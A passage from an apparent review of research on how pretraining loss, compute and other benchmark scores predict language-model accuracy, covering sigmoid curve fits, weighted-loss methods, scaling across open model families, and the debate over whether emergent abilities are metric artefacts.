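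The final validation losses were almost equal, 1.606 with AdamW and 1.602 with Nexus. But the Nexus model scored 59% on GSM8K, compared with 44% for the AdamW model. It also scored higher on MATH (40% compared with 32%) and HumanEval (47% compared with 43%). It scored only one point higher on MMLU and three points lower on GPQA. Its average over eight benchmarks was about three points higher.

A loss difference of 0.004 can't plausibly account for that. When Chen and colleagues replaced AdamW with Muon, another optimizer, the loss fell by 0.029 and average accuracy rose by 2.3 points. At that rate, 0.004 would correspond to about 0.3 points. When they increased the size of Nexus's trial steps from 0.01 to 0.10, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2%, even though the loss also rose slightly, from 1.598 to 1.602.

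The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Two models with 1 billion parameters both had a loss of 1.826, and one scored only two points higher than the other on GSM8K and 1.7 points higher on average.

The Nexus result is compatible with the finding that optimizers hardly matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied only conventional settings, and they say that unusual training methods might move the curve. Task loss also changed little in the Nexus experiment. On GSM8K it fell from 1.259 to 1.227, which would be hard to see on a plot whose curves are several tenths apart, yet accuracy rose by 15 points. On MMLU it fell more, from 2.265 to 2.179, but accuracy hardly changed. So two models can lie on almost the same curve from loss to task loss and still have very different scores.

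The shape of a network may matter too. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on benchmarks.

**After fine-tuning.** Developers usually train a base model further before releasing a product, which can weaken the link between pretraining loss and benchmark accuracy. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on several kinds of task, including six datasets of worked reasoning.

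Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better, but there were clear reversals. In one group of OLMo-2 models, with about 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.6088. Weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both models did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, the ranking was reversed. The three base models averaged 61%, 60% and 56% on five standard benchmarks, and those with lower loss scored higher. The study is therefore evidence against using pretraining loss to choose a model for fine-tuning, but not against using it to predict the scores of base models.

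Han and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay makes a model easier to change, partly because its internal representations separate topics and sentiments more cleanly. They note that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, while the evidence for the effect of weight decay comes from controlled comparisons. They add that the results may not hold for models that are larger or trained for much longer.

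Learning rate decay is another such setting. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the base model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained without this step could do worse before fine-tuning but best after it. When fitting a curve to open models, it is safest to use only base models, because a chat version's score also reflects its later training.

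### Weighting the tokens that matter

*Capability Salience Vector* proposes that a different average of the loss might predict benchmark scores better than the usual one. It first confirms that the usual average predicts scores poorly across datasets. Two series of models trained on the same sources in different proportions scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench) for the same compute. Open models with equal loss per character also had different scores on MMLU and BBH.

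An ordinary average weights every token equally, but most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from grammar or earlier words. A 100-token solution might have only five tokens that require reasoning. If model A has a loss of 0.60 on each ordinary token and 1.00 on each of the five, while model B has losses of 0.55 and 1.95, both average 0.62, because B's small advantage on 95 tokens cancels its large disadvantage on the other five. But at each of those five positions, A gives the right token a probability of 37%, and B gives it only 14%.

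The method uses the models' benchmark scores to learn which tokens to count. The researchers collected 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks' validation sets, and recorded every model's loss on every token. Because the models split text differently, the method spreads each token's loss evenly over its characters, then regroups the characters into one common set of tokens. For example, if a model has a loss of 1.6 on the token "swapping", each of the eight letters gets 0.2. If the common set splits the word into "swap" and "ping", each half gets 0.8.

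A small language model with 1.8 billion parameters then reads the text. A new final layer turns its internal activations into one weight per token, while the rest of that model stays fixed. Multiplying each loss by its weight, adding up the results and dividing by the number of characters gives each open model a single score. The procedure has two alternating steps:

1. With the weights held fixed, fit the midpoint and steepness of a sigmoid from this score to benchmark accuracy.
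2. With the sigmoid held fixed, adjust the final layer so that the token weights reduce the squared error of the predicted accuracies.

Most benchmarks needed fewer than 300 training steps, or one to three hours on one GPU. For BBH, one of the texts described people swapping coloured balls, and the largest weights were on tokens that a model could predict only by keeping track of the swaps.

The researchers applied the method to more than 50 open models, fitting it on smaller ones and testing it on larger ones such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. They compared it with sigmoids fitted to the plain average loss on the same text and to the task loss. Converted from mean squared errors, the typical errors in percentage points were:

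| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The weighting cut the error by more than half on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. In HellaSwag, models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, so perhaps most tokens are relevant to it. The task loss had the largest error on every benchmark, although Bhagia and colleagues had used it for models trained with one recipe. The researchers think the loss on a benchmark's correct answers is especially sensitive to each developer's choice of training data.

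Part of the plain average's error may come from extrapolation, because the test models were larger than those used for the fit. The weighted loss also has an advantage over the other two, because its many adjustable weights are fitted to the benchmark scores themselves. Testing on held-out models guards against simple memorisation, but the fit included smaller models from the same families as most of them. Models from a new developer with an unusual training mixture would be a harder test.

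The researchers came closest to such a test with their own two series of models. They learned the weights from the open models and the early checkpoints of both series, then predicted later scores with a typical error of about one point. However, the early checkpoints already contained some information about the new mixtures.

### A curve through models trained on different data

If a single loss determined a model's score on every benchmark, two models that nearly tie on one benchmark, where its curve is rising, would have nearly the same loss and so would nearly tie on every other benchmark. This can be tested without measuring any losses. *Capability Salience Vector* reports similar MMLU scores for the base models Yi-6B and InternLM2-7B, 64.1% and 65.8%, but GSM8K scores of 39.6% and 70.0%. No single loss can explain both results, whatever text it is measured on, unless the GSM8K curve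 is so steep that a tiny difference in loss changes the score by 30 points.

A natural fix is to give each training dataset its own midpoint. Data close to a benchmark then raises the midpoint, so a model can reach a given score at a higher loss. Data can be close to a benchmark because it contains more mathematics or better explanations, but also because it is contaminated with benchmark examples. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on a private dataset because the public ones contained training examples from their benchmarks, which inflated some scores.

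With a steepness of 15 and a chance level of 25%, as in the earlier example, moving the midpoint by only 0.05 nats changes accuracy by up to 14 points. If the midpoints vary at random between developers, the models scatter around the pooled curve, which is flatter than each developer's own curve. The pooled curve can therefore hide a steep rise that each developer's models show.

The opposite error can arise if newer models have both lower losses and training data that suits the benchmark better. Suppose an older family has its sigmoid's midpoint at a loss of 2.0 and a newer one has it at 2.1. Two older models with losses of 2.2 and 2.1 score 29% and 39%, and two newer ones with losses of 2.05 and 1.95 score 76% and 93%. On a plot of all four, accuracy jumps by 37 points as the loss falls from 2.1 to 2.05. In the older family, the same fall would add only 10 points. Someone who didn't know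 about the change in training data could easily mistake the jump for a threshold in the loss.

The steepness of a pooled curve is therefore poor evidence about how suddenly an ability appears during training. Measuring the loss on text close to the benchmark, as SuperValid does, may reduce the differences between midpoints. Another option is to fit one steepness for all families and a separate midpoint for each. This requires at least two models per family, preferably on the rising part of the curve, because shifting the midpoint is enough to match any single model's score.

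## What the fitted curves show across open model families

Several research groups have fitted curves to open models from many developers despite these shifting midpoints. Their plots look alike, but the horizontal axes differ. Some groups measured every model's loss on the same text. Another calculated each model's loss from its size and amount of training data. Others used training compute or scores on other benchmarks. The scaling-law account is about loss, so only the plots of measured loss test it directly.

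### SuperValid and its purpose-written text

Sun and colleagues, who built SuperValid at Ant Group, wanted a validation text on which loss would track ability even when models had learned from very different data. They produced a separate text for each of their six domains, in four steps:

1. A language model reads each benchmark question and lists up to six concepts that someone would need in order to answer it.
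2. A search tool finds passages about each concept in FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.
3. A second language model discards passages that have little to do with the concept.
4. The first model turns the remaining passages into study material, with explanations, multiple-choice questions, answers and worked analyses.

In one example, the benchmark question is which disorder an obese person with a breathing-related sleep problem most likely has, and the answer is sleep apnea. The first step picks out concepts such as obstructive sleep apnea and narcolepsy, and the search finds a page on sleep apnea and depression. The finished text explains the causes and signs of sleep apnea, followed by new questions about them. The full collection has 86,102 samples.

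Each plot shows a model's loss on one domain's text against its average score on the two or three benchmarks in that domain. For knowledge, these are MMLU and two Chinese counterparts, C-Eval and CMMLU. For reasoning, they are HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Mathematics and programming have two domains each.

Sun and colleagues repeated the knowledge fit with two simpler texts, and both gave larger errors than the newly written text. The typical miss was 8.5 points with the benchmark questions and their answers, 4.8 points with the web passages from the search, and 2.6 points with the newly written text. The large error with the benchmarks' own text agrees with *Capability Salience Vector*, where the task loss had the largest errors.

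The evidence comes from only 14 open base models. Eight are Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 30 billion parameters. The other six are GLM-4.5-Air, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Ant Group's own Ling-Mini. Each fit adjusts just two constants, so an overly flexible formula can't explain the small errors. But Sun and colleagues don't describe any held-out open models, so the typical error of about four points was measured on the same models used to fit the curves.

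Few, if any, of these models can be near the floor on knowledge. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists an MMLU score of 39% for Qwen1.5-0.5B, an older model of the same size as the smallest of the 14. The same model scored 12% on HumanEval, where chance is close to zero. The programming curves may therefore have a point or two near the floor, while the knowledge curve probably covers only the middle and upper parts of the S.

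The text may also favour some models. A Qwen model wrote it, so other Qwen models may predict its style more easily. Many samples contain multiple-choice questions, so the loss partly reflects familiarity with the format that MMLU and C-Eval use. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the text is based on the benchmarks and may share their biases. They also acknowledge that measuring loss per token with each model's own tokenizer is a weakness.

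Their own training runs are better evidence that the choice of text can keep a curve from shifting. In one experiment, they trained three models with different architectures and data mixtures and compared loss with C-Eval scores. The three models did not fall on one curve when loss was measured on ordinary held-out text. Applying the token weights from *Capability Salience Vector*, which they learned on two of the runs, did not fix this. With the SuperValid loss, the models came much closer to a single sigmoid.

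In another experiment, they trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic data halfway through. Sigmoids fitted to the two halves were far apart when plotted against ordinary validation loss, but nearly coincided when plotted against SuperValid loss. This tests only one change of data, but it is the kind of change that should make an ordinary loss-to-accuracy curve fail.

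### A straight line through 31 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, also measured loss, but they fitted a straight line. The title refers to compression because a model with a lower loss can encode a text in fewer bits. They used 31 open base models, 19 general-purpose and 12 specialised in code or mathematics. To limit the chance that a model had already seen the text, they collected web pages, GitHub code and mathematics preprints from mid to late 2023, about 100 million characters or more of each.

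They then compared bits per character with the models' average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, and the fitted line was typically off by 3.1 points. This line is based on the 19 general-purpose models, because the specialised models were tested only in their own area. For MMLU alone, the correlation was −0.89 and the typical error was about two points.

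A straight line and a sigmoid are nearly the same over much of the score range. If a sigmoid rises from 0% to 100%, a straight line can stay within two points of it between scores of 20% and 80%. That gap is smaller than the typical error of Huang and colleagues' overall line, so results from models in this range can't show which shape is right. The straight line must fail at the ends, because it eventually predicts scores below zero and above 100%.

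Huang and colleagues left out the lower end by choosing only well-trained models, because scores from weaker models are noisy. The abilities were probably already present in the models they chose, and they add that the result may not hold for models in which an ability has yet to emerge. They also gave the models MMLU questions without the options and scored them on the text of the answers instead of the letters, which avoids one source of flat scores.

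The linear fit also depends on measuring loss on text that matches the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code, the correlation was much weaker. The mismatch was milder for MMLU, where measuring loss on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation to −0.93.

Some families stayed off the line even with well-matched text. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored consistently above it on two programming benchmarks, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained them on similar tasks. Three Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics. They gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable words in GSM8K and MATH questions, a sign that these questions had been in their training data. Huang and colleagues excluded the three from the mathematics fit. This was reasonable, but the reported correlation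 therefore describes only models that passed a contamination check, and someone who fits a curve to every open model should expect a weaker correlation.

The exact shape of the curve is still in dispute. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) gave open code models light extra training to make the comparison fairer, then tested them on tasks in several programming languages. It reports a logarithmic relationship between bits per character and score. A logarithmic curve flattens as loss increases, much like the lower half of a sigmoid.

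### Loss calculated from size and data

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) show a sigmoid relating loss to MMLU accuracy, but they calculated the losses rather than measuring them. They took each model's parameter and training token counts from a dataset by David Owen and put them into a scaling law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Such a loss contains no information about a model beyond its size and the amount of its training data. Two models with the same number of parameters and tokens get the same loss, even if one learned from textbooks and the other from spam. If developers always divided compute between size and data in the best proportion, the calculated loss would depend on compute alone. Gundlach and colleagues give a version of the law for this case:

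L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

The table below applies this version to six open models, with compute and MMLU scores from Ruan and colleagues.

| Model | Training compute (10^21 FLOP) | Calculated loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 | 2.28 | 44% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.6 | 2.07 | 26% |
| OPT 66B | 71.3 | 2.01 | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.0 | 2.00 | 44% |
| Yi 6B | 108 | 1.99 | 64% |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 1.94 | 31% |

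BLOOM has the lowest calculated loss but scores far below Yi 6B. Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B even though its calculated loss is much higher. Phi-1.5 is an extreme case, because Microsoft trained it partly on text that other models had generated, and its compute total doesn't include generating that text. But the other five models don't fall on a single rising curve either.

Gundlach and colleagues used size and data separately for their plot, which is a small improvement because it distinguishes a large model with little training from a small model with a lot. This approach still doesn't account for better data or a better architecture, which were the main reasons for preferring loss to compute. The plot is therefore close to a curve of accuracy against compute with a relabelled axis. They justify it in much the same way. Owen had already modelled MMLU as a sigmoid of compute, and since loss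 falls steadily as compute grows, one curve can be converted into the other.

Their sigmoid has a ceiling of 80%, and no model in their data scored higher. They use the curve to argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to those with large ones, and they note that the size of the predicted gap depends on this ceiling. Because the ceiling is taken from the best models so far, it is a weak basis for forecasts about better ones.

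### Training compute and what happens after pretraining

Owen's 2024 paper, *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, explicitly plots compute. According to Ruan and colleagues, Owen pooled public models from different families even though some use compute more efficiently than others. In the table, models with about the same compute can differ by tens of points on MMLU, which gives a rough idea of how much efficiency matters.

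Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, handled this spread by fitting the upper edge of the cloud of points instead of its middle. They wanted to estimate the score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Their curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, placed so that about 98% of models with similar compute score at or below it. They fitted it by penalising a model one point above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model one point below, which pushes the curve up to that level.

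Fitting the curve to the single best model at each level of compute would have let one odd result determine it. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%.

The main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues grouped its models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on the next period. They compared only models within the range of compute that both periods covered. This comparison tests whether a curve stays valid as training methods improve, but it doesn't test extrapolation to larger models.

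The old curves still worked well for newer models on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of multistep reasoning). On these, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, too many newer models scored above the curve, so the boundary had moved up. The boundary also moved somewhat on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

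This is good evidence that compute matters, but weaker evidence that the curve is S-shaped. In the following period, a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On Zhang and colleagues' fitting penalty, the sigmoid did 21% better than the flat line, but only about 1% better than a step function with one constant score for each range of compute. A sigmoid conveniently summarizes these boundaries, though other rising curves might do about as well.

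Zhang and colleagues later tested 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit of accuracy on most tasks. MATH was again the main exception, and its upper limit had risen mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

Post-training explains much of the difference between tasks. Official base models scored close to the boundary for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and IFEval. Post-training doesn't change a model's pretraining compute or pretraining loss, so it moves a point straight up on a plot of accuracy against either. It may not add much to total compute either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

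The model size that a task appears to require can change greatly over time. Zhang and colleagues separately estimated the score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at different dates. On the hardest MATH problems, it rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Someone who had looked only at the early models might have concluded that 13 billion parameters were far too few for hard mathematics. These figures hold model size fixed but not compute, and newer models of a given size have often trained on more text.

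**A sigmoid for reinforcement learning.** Progress during this later training can follow an S-shaped curve of its own. Khatri and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone. R starts at R₀ and approaches the ceiling A. It reaches half of its total gain at C = C_mid, and B sets the steepness. The curve is an ordinary sigmoid in the logarithm of C.

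For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. But the fitted constants apply only to that model, dataset and training recipe. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision alone raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the flat upper part of the curve usually appears only late in training, after far more compute than most groups have. In its experiments, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fitted about as well as the sigmoid. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more for coding and planning.

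No single curve therefore relates pretraining loss to the accuracy of finished products. Huang et al. and Sun et al. avoided this problem by using base models, but few people use base models directly.

### Scores on other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores, instead of loss or compute, to predict performance on other tasks. They collected scores for 77 base models on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The models came from 21 families and had 70 million to 180 billion parameters.

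The eight scores rise and fall together to a large extent, so Ruan and colleagues first compressed them with principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most, then for the next most informative sum, and so on. The first sum is roughly an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three accounted for about 97%. A sigmoid turns these three numbers into a predicted error rate:

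error = h / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

S₁ to S₃ are the three sums for a given model, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The constant h, which could range from 0.8 to 1, allows for tasks on which even a very weak model gets some answers right by chance.

Within each family, the first sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families needed different amounts of compute to reach the same level. Ruan and colleagues therefore converted each model's sum into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to reach it. The FLOP values on the horizontal axis of their plots are benchmark scores expressed in different units.

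The most relevant test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, which used 8.4·10^22 FLOP, and then predicted the performance of the remaining 30.

For the two arithmetic tasks this was too easy, because many of the 47 models already scored nearly perfectly. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the predictors and cut the compute limit to a quarter, about 2·10^22 FLOP. GPT-3's arithmetic first rose above zero at about that level, but newer models with similar compute could already do these sums well. This is another sign that a threshold in compute isn't a fixed property of a task.

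The curves fitted smoothly on all four tasks and predicted the stronger models' performance much better than compute or model size did. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than a test on an ordinary held-out set, because they couldn't adjust the method after seeing the results.

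The same approach worked for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Fitted to weaker models, it accurately predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two agent benchmarks, even though GPT-4 scored more than 10 points above those models. HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions, so programming ability seems useful for predicting how well a model will do as an agent.

As with curves based on loss, these successes are compatible with sudden changes inside the models. If a mechanism appears abruptly and improves programming, general knowledge and subtraction at the same time, a smooth curve can still relate subtraction to the other benchmarks.

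The weaker models had also already begun to improve. Ruan and colleagues describe their performance as only slightly above random, which makes the forecasts impressive. But such scores are much more informative than random ones, and because each fit used many models, even small gains could show where the rise began. The result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the rise from models that were all guessing.

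*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the main component largely stands in for model size and that the method overfits the benchmarks used to build it. The thesis's alternative model, which separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, predicted unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. But size predicted the four emergent tasks less accurately than the components did, so it can't be the whole explanation. These objections weaken the claim that the components are distinct abilities, such as reasoning or programming, more than they weaken the case for using them in forecasting.

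### What a good fit can say about emergence

A good fit can rule out a sudden jump only if enough models lie on the steep part of the curve. Suppose 14 models are spread evenly over 1 nat of loss, about 0.08 nats apart. If the sigmoid has a steepness of 15, the middle 80% of the rise spans 0.29 nats and contains three or four models. Intermediate scores from those models would be evidence against a single jump. With a steepness of 60, the same part of the rise spans only 0.07 nats and contains at most one model. A steep sigmoid and a sudden jump would then fit almost equally well, and measuring the same models more carefully wouldn't show which was correct.

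The start of the rise is even harder to determine. On a sigmoid with a steepness of 15 for a four-option test, a model whose loss is 0.2 nats above the midpoint should score 28.6%. If the ability instead appeared only below a threshold slightly lower than that model's loss, the model would score 25%. This 3.6-point difference is smaller than the typical error in the SuperValid fits, so scores from a few models near the floor wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish a sigmoid from a threshold. Huang and colleagues excluded such models.

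Averaging can also hide a jump. If one of the three benchmarks in a SuperValid domain jumps by 30 points, the domain's average rises by only 10. The same jump would raise Huang and colleagues' average of 12 benchmarks by 2.5 points if all of them counted equally. Broad averages are good for comparing models, but finding thresholds requires looking at single tasks, as Ruan and colleagues did.

The fits are more informative about predictability. With more models and other benchmark scores available, Ruan and colleagues could use smaller models to predict emergent abilities on the four tasks they tested. Wei and colleagues' view that this can't be done was too pessimistic for those tasks.

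## How the choice of metric can make gradual progress look sudden

Some steep rises in benchmark scores may come from how researchers grade the answers. BIG-Bench's creators had noticed that certain jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that observation into a general argument and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which gives the best-known version of the metric explanation.

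### From one token to a whole answer

The argument starts with the loss on the tokens of the correct answer. Suppose that this loss, ℓ nats per token, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−ℓ), so it rises smoothly. But many benchmarks use exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, then

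exact match ≈ p^k = exp(−kℓ)

Token edit distance gives partial credit instead. It counts the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, its expected value is k(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Probability p per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
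|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to exact match, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 1.5 errors and adds 49 points.

A small test set makes progress look even more sudden. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to lack the ability. The third cause, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that researchers often have very few large models. The steep part of the curve may then have no points on it, which makes a gradual rise look like a jump.

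GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this account well. Berti and colleagues cite them as a striking example of a sudden breakthrough. The score was about 1% with 6.7 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of the score is kℓ, the total loss on the answer, which falls from 4.6 to 2.5 to 0.22. A power law in the number of parameters, fitted to the first two values, has an exponent of about 0.9 and predicts a score of 79% at 175 billion parameters. The close match is partly luck, since a first score of 2% instead of 1% would have led to a prediction of 63%. Still, these three scores can be explained without a break in the underlying trend.

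An exponent of 0.9 is far larger than the exponents for loss on ordinary text. With an exponent like 0.05, no realistic increase in size would take a model from 8% to 80%. The smooth scaling law for general text is therefore not enough to support the metric explanation. The loss on the task's own answers must also fall smoothly, and much faster. Researchers have to check this for each task, because a smooth average loss can hide abrupt changes, as in the earlier example of discrete skills.

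### If the errors are not independent

Besides independence, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that every token is equally hard. They concede that both assumptions are false but keep them because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how errors cluster. If a model gets 90% of all tokens right across a set of ten-token answers, exact match is 90% when the errors are concentrated in one entirely wrong answer out of every ten, 35% when errors are independent, and zero when every answer contains exactly one error. When errors cluster completely, exact match equals p, so the formula's sharpening disappears.

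Errors are likely to cluster somewhat, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of tokens right on the other half. Its average token accuracy is again 90%, but its exact match is about 55%. An error in one token can also cause errors in later ones. A forgotten carry can make the next digit of a sum wrong, and a wrong step early in a long solution can invalidate everything after it.

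The chain rule of probability accounts for dependence between the tokens of an answer. If p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is that of the second given the first, and so on, their product is exactly the probability that a model sampling from its own distribution writes the correct answer. This product still rises sharply when many of the probabilities rise together, but not when the difficulty lies in one token. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has a probability q, exact match is about 0.91q, so a jump in the score would have to come from a jump in q.

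### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered to the public. These had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved gradually. They also generated more test questions. On these larger tests, all four models scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^k implies.

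The larger tests are the stronger evidence because they keep the same metric. They show that the smaller models already had a little of the ability, which doesn't fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. But they cover only four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest, so a smooth-looking line can't rule out a jump between those two.

Berti and colleagues dispute that edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Conversely, 399 is only one away from 400, but all three digits are wrong. Popular accounts of the argument tend to blur the difference between edit distance and numerical closeness. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* justifies partial credit by saying that 376 is a much better answer to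 100 plus 278 than −9.34, which is a point about numerical closeness.

Edit distance is a reasonable choice for testing the p^k mechanism, because the mechanism concerns how many tokens are right, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can add. A model can get more digits right by learning the usual length of a sum, or by adding each column and ignoring carries. Edit distance could therefore improve gradually while a model learns several shortcuts and then suddenly learns to carry.

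Berti and colleagues also replotted the curves and found them irregular for several answer lengths. They object to the logarithmic accuracy axis that Schaeffer and colleagues used for the larger tests, because it makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look like another step of the same size. The axis suits the hypothesis, since the logarithm of p^k is k times the logarithm of p. But it doesn't make the rise smaller, and Berti and colleagues reasonably ask whether going from 10% to 100% isn't a significant jump. They add that the claimed match between the formula and the data has no error bounds or statistical test.

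Some critics also object to the horizontal axis, because a logarithmic scale for compute squeezes large increases together. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### The survey of BIG-Bench metrics

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should appear under every sensible metric, while an artefact should appear only under some. To find candidate jumps, they ordered the models by size and used an emergence score, which is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the median change from one model to the next. The score is negative if the worst result came from a larger model than the best result did.

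Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, four did, and two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

These counts are suggestive but hard to interpret. Some of the 39 metrics, such as the scores for gender bias, suit only a few tasks and had little chance to show a jump. If most tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grade, most real jumps would appear under those two as well. The counts also depend on the cut-off for the emergence score, which was 100 according to Berti and colleagues. The score is high mainly when results barely change before a large jump. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so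 the emergence score is only 8.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps could be chance, because BIG-Bench offers so many places to look. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. (These multiply to 88,000 combinations, not the million or so that they give.)

Next they took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct option. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Berti and colleagues note that this test covered just three tasks, one of which hadn't shown a jump in the first place.

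Wei and colleagues had considered the choice of metric as an explanation for sudden jumps a year earlier and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". They rescored three tasks that require written answers with all of BIG-Bench's metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit by comparing an answer's wording with a reference, and the scores rose abruptly under every metric.

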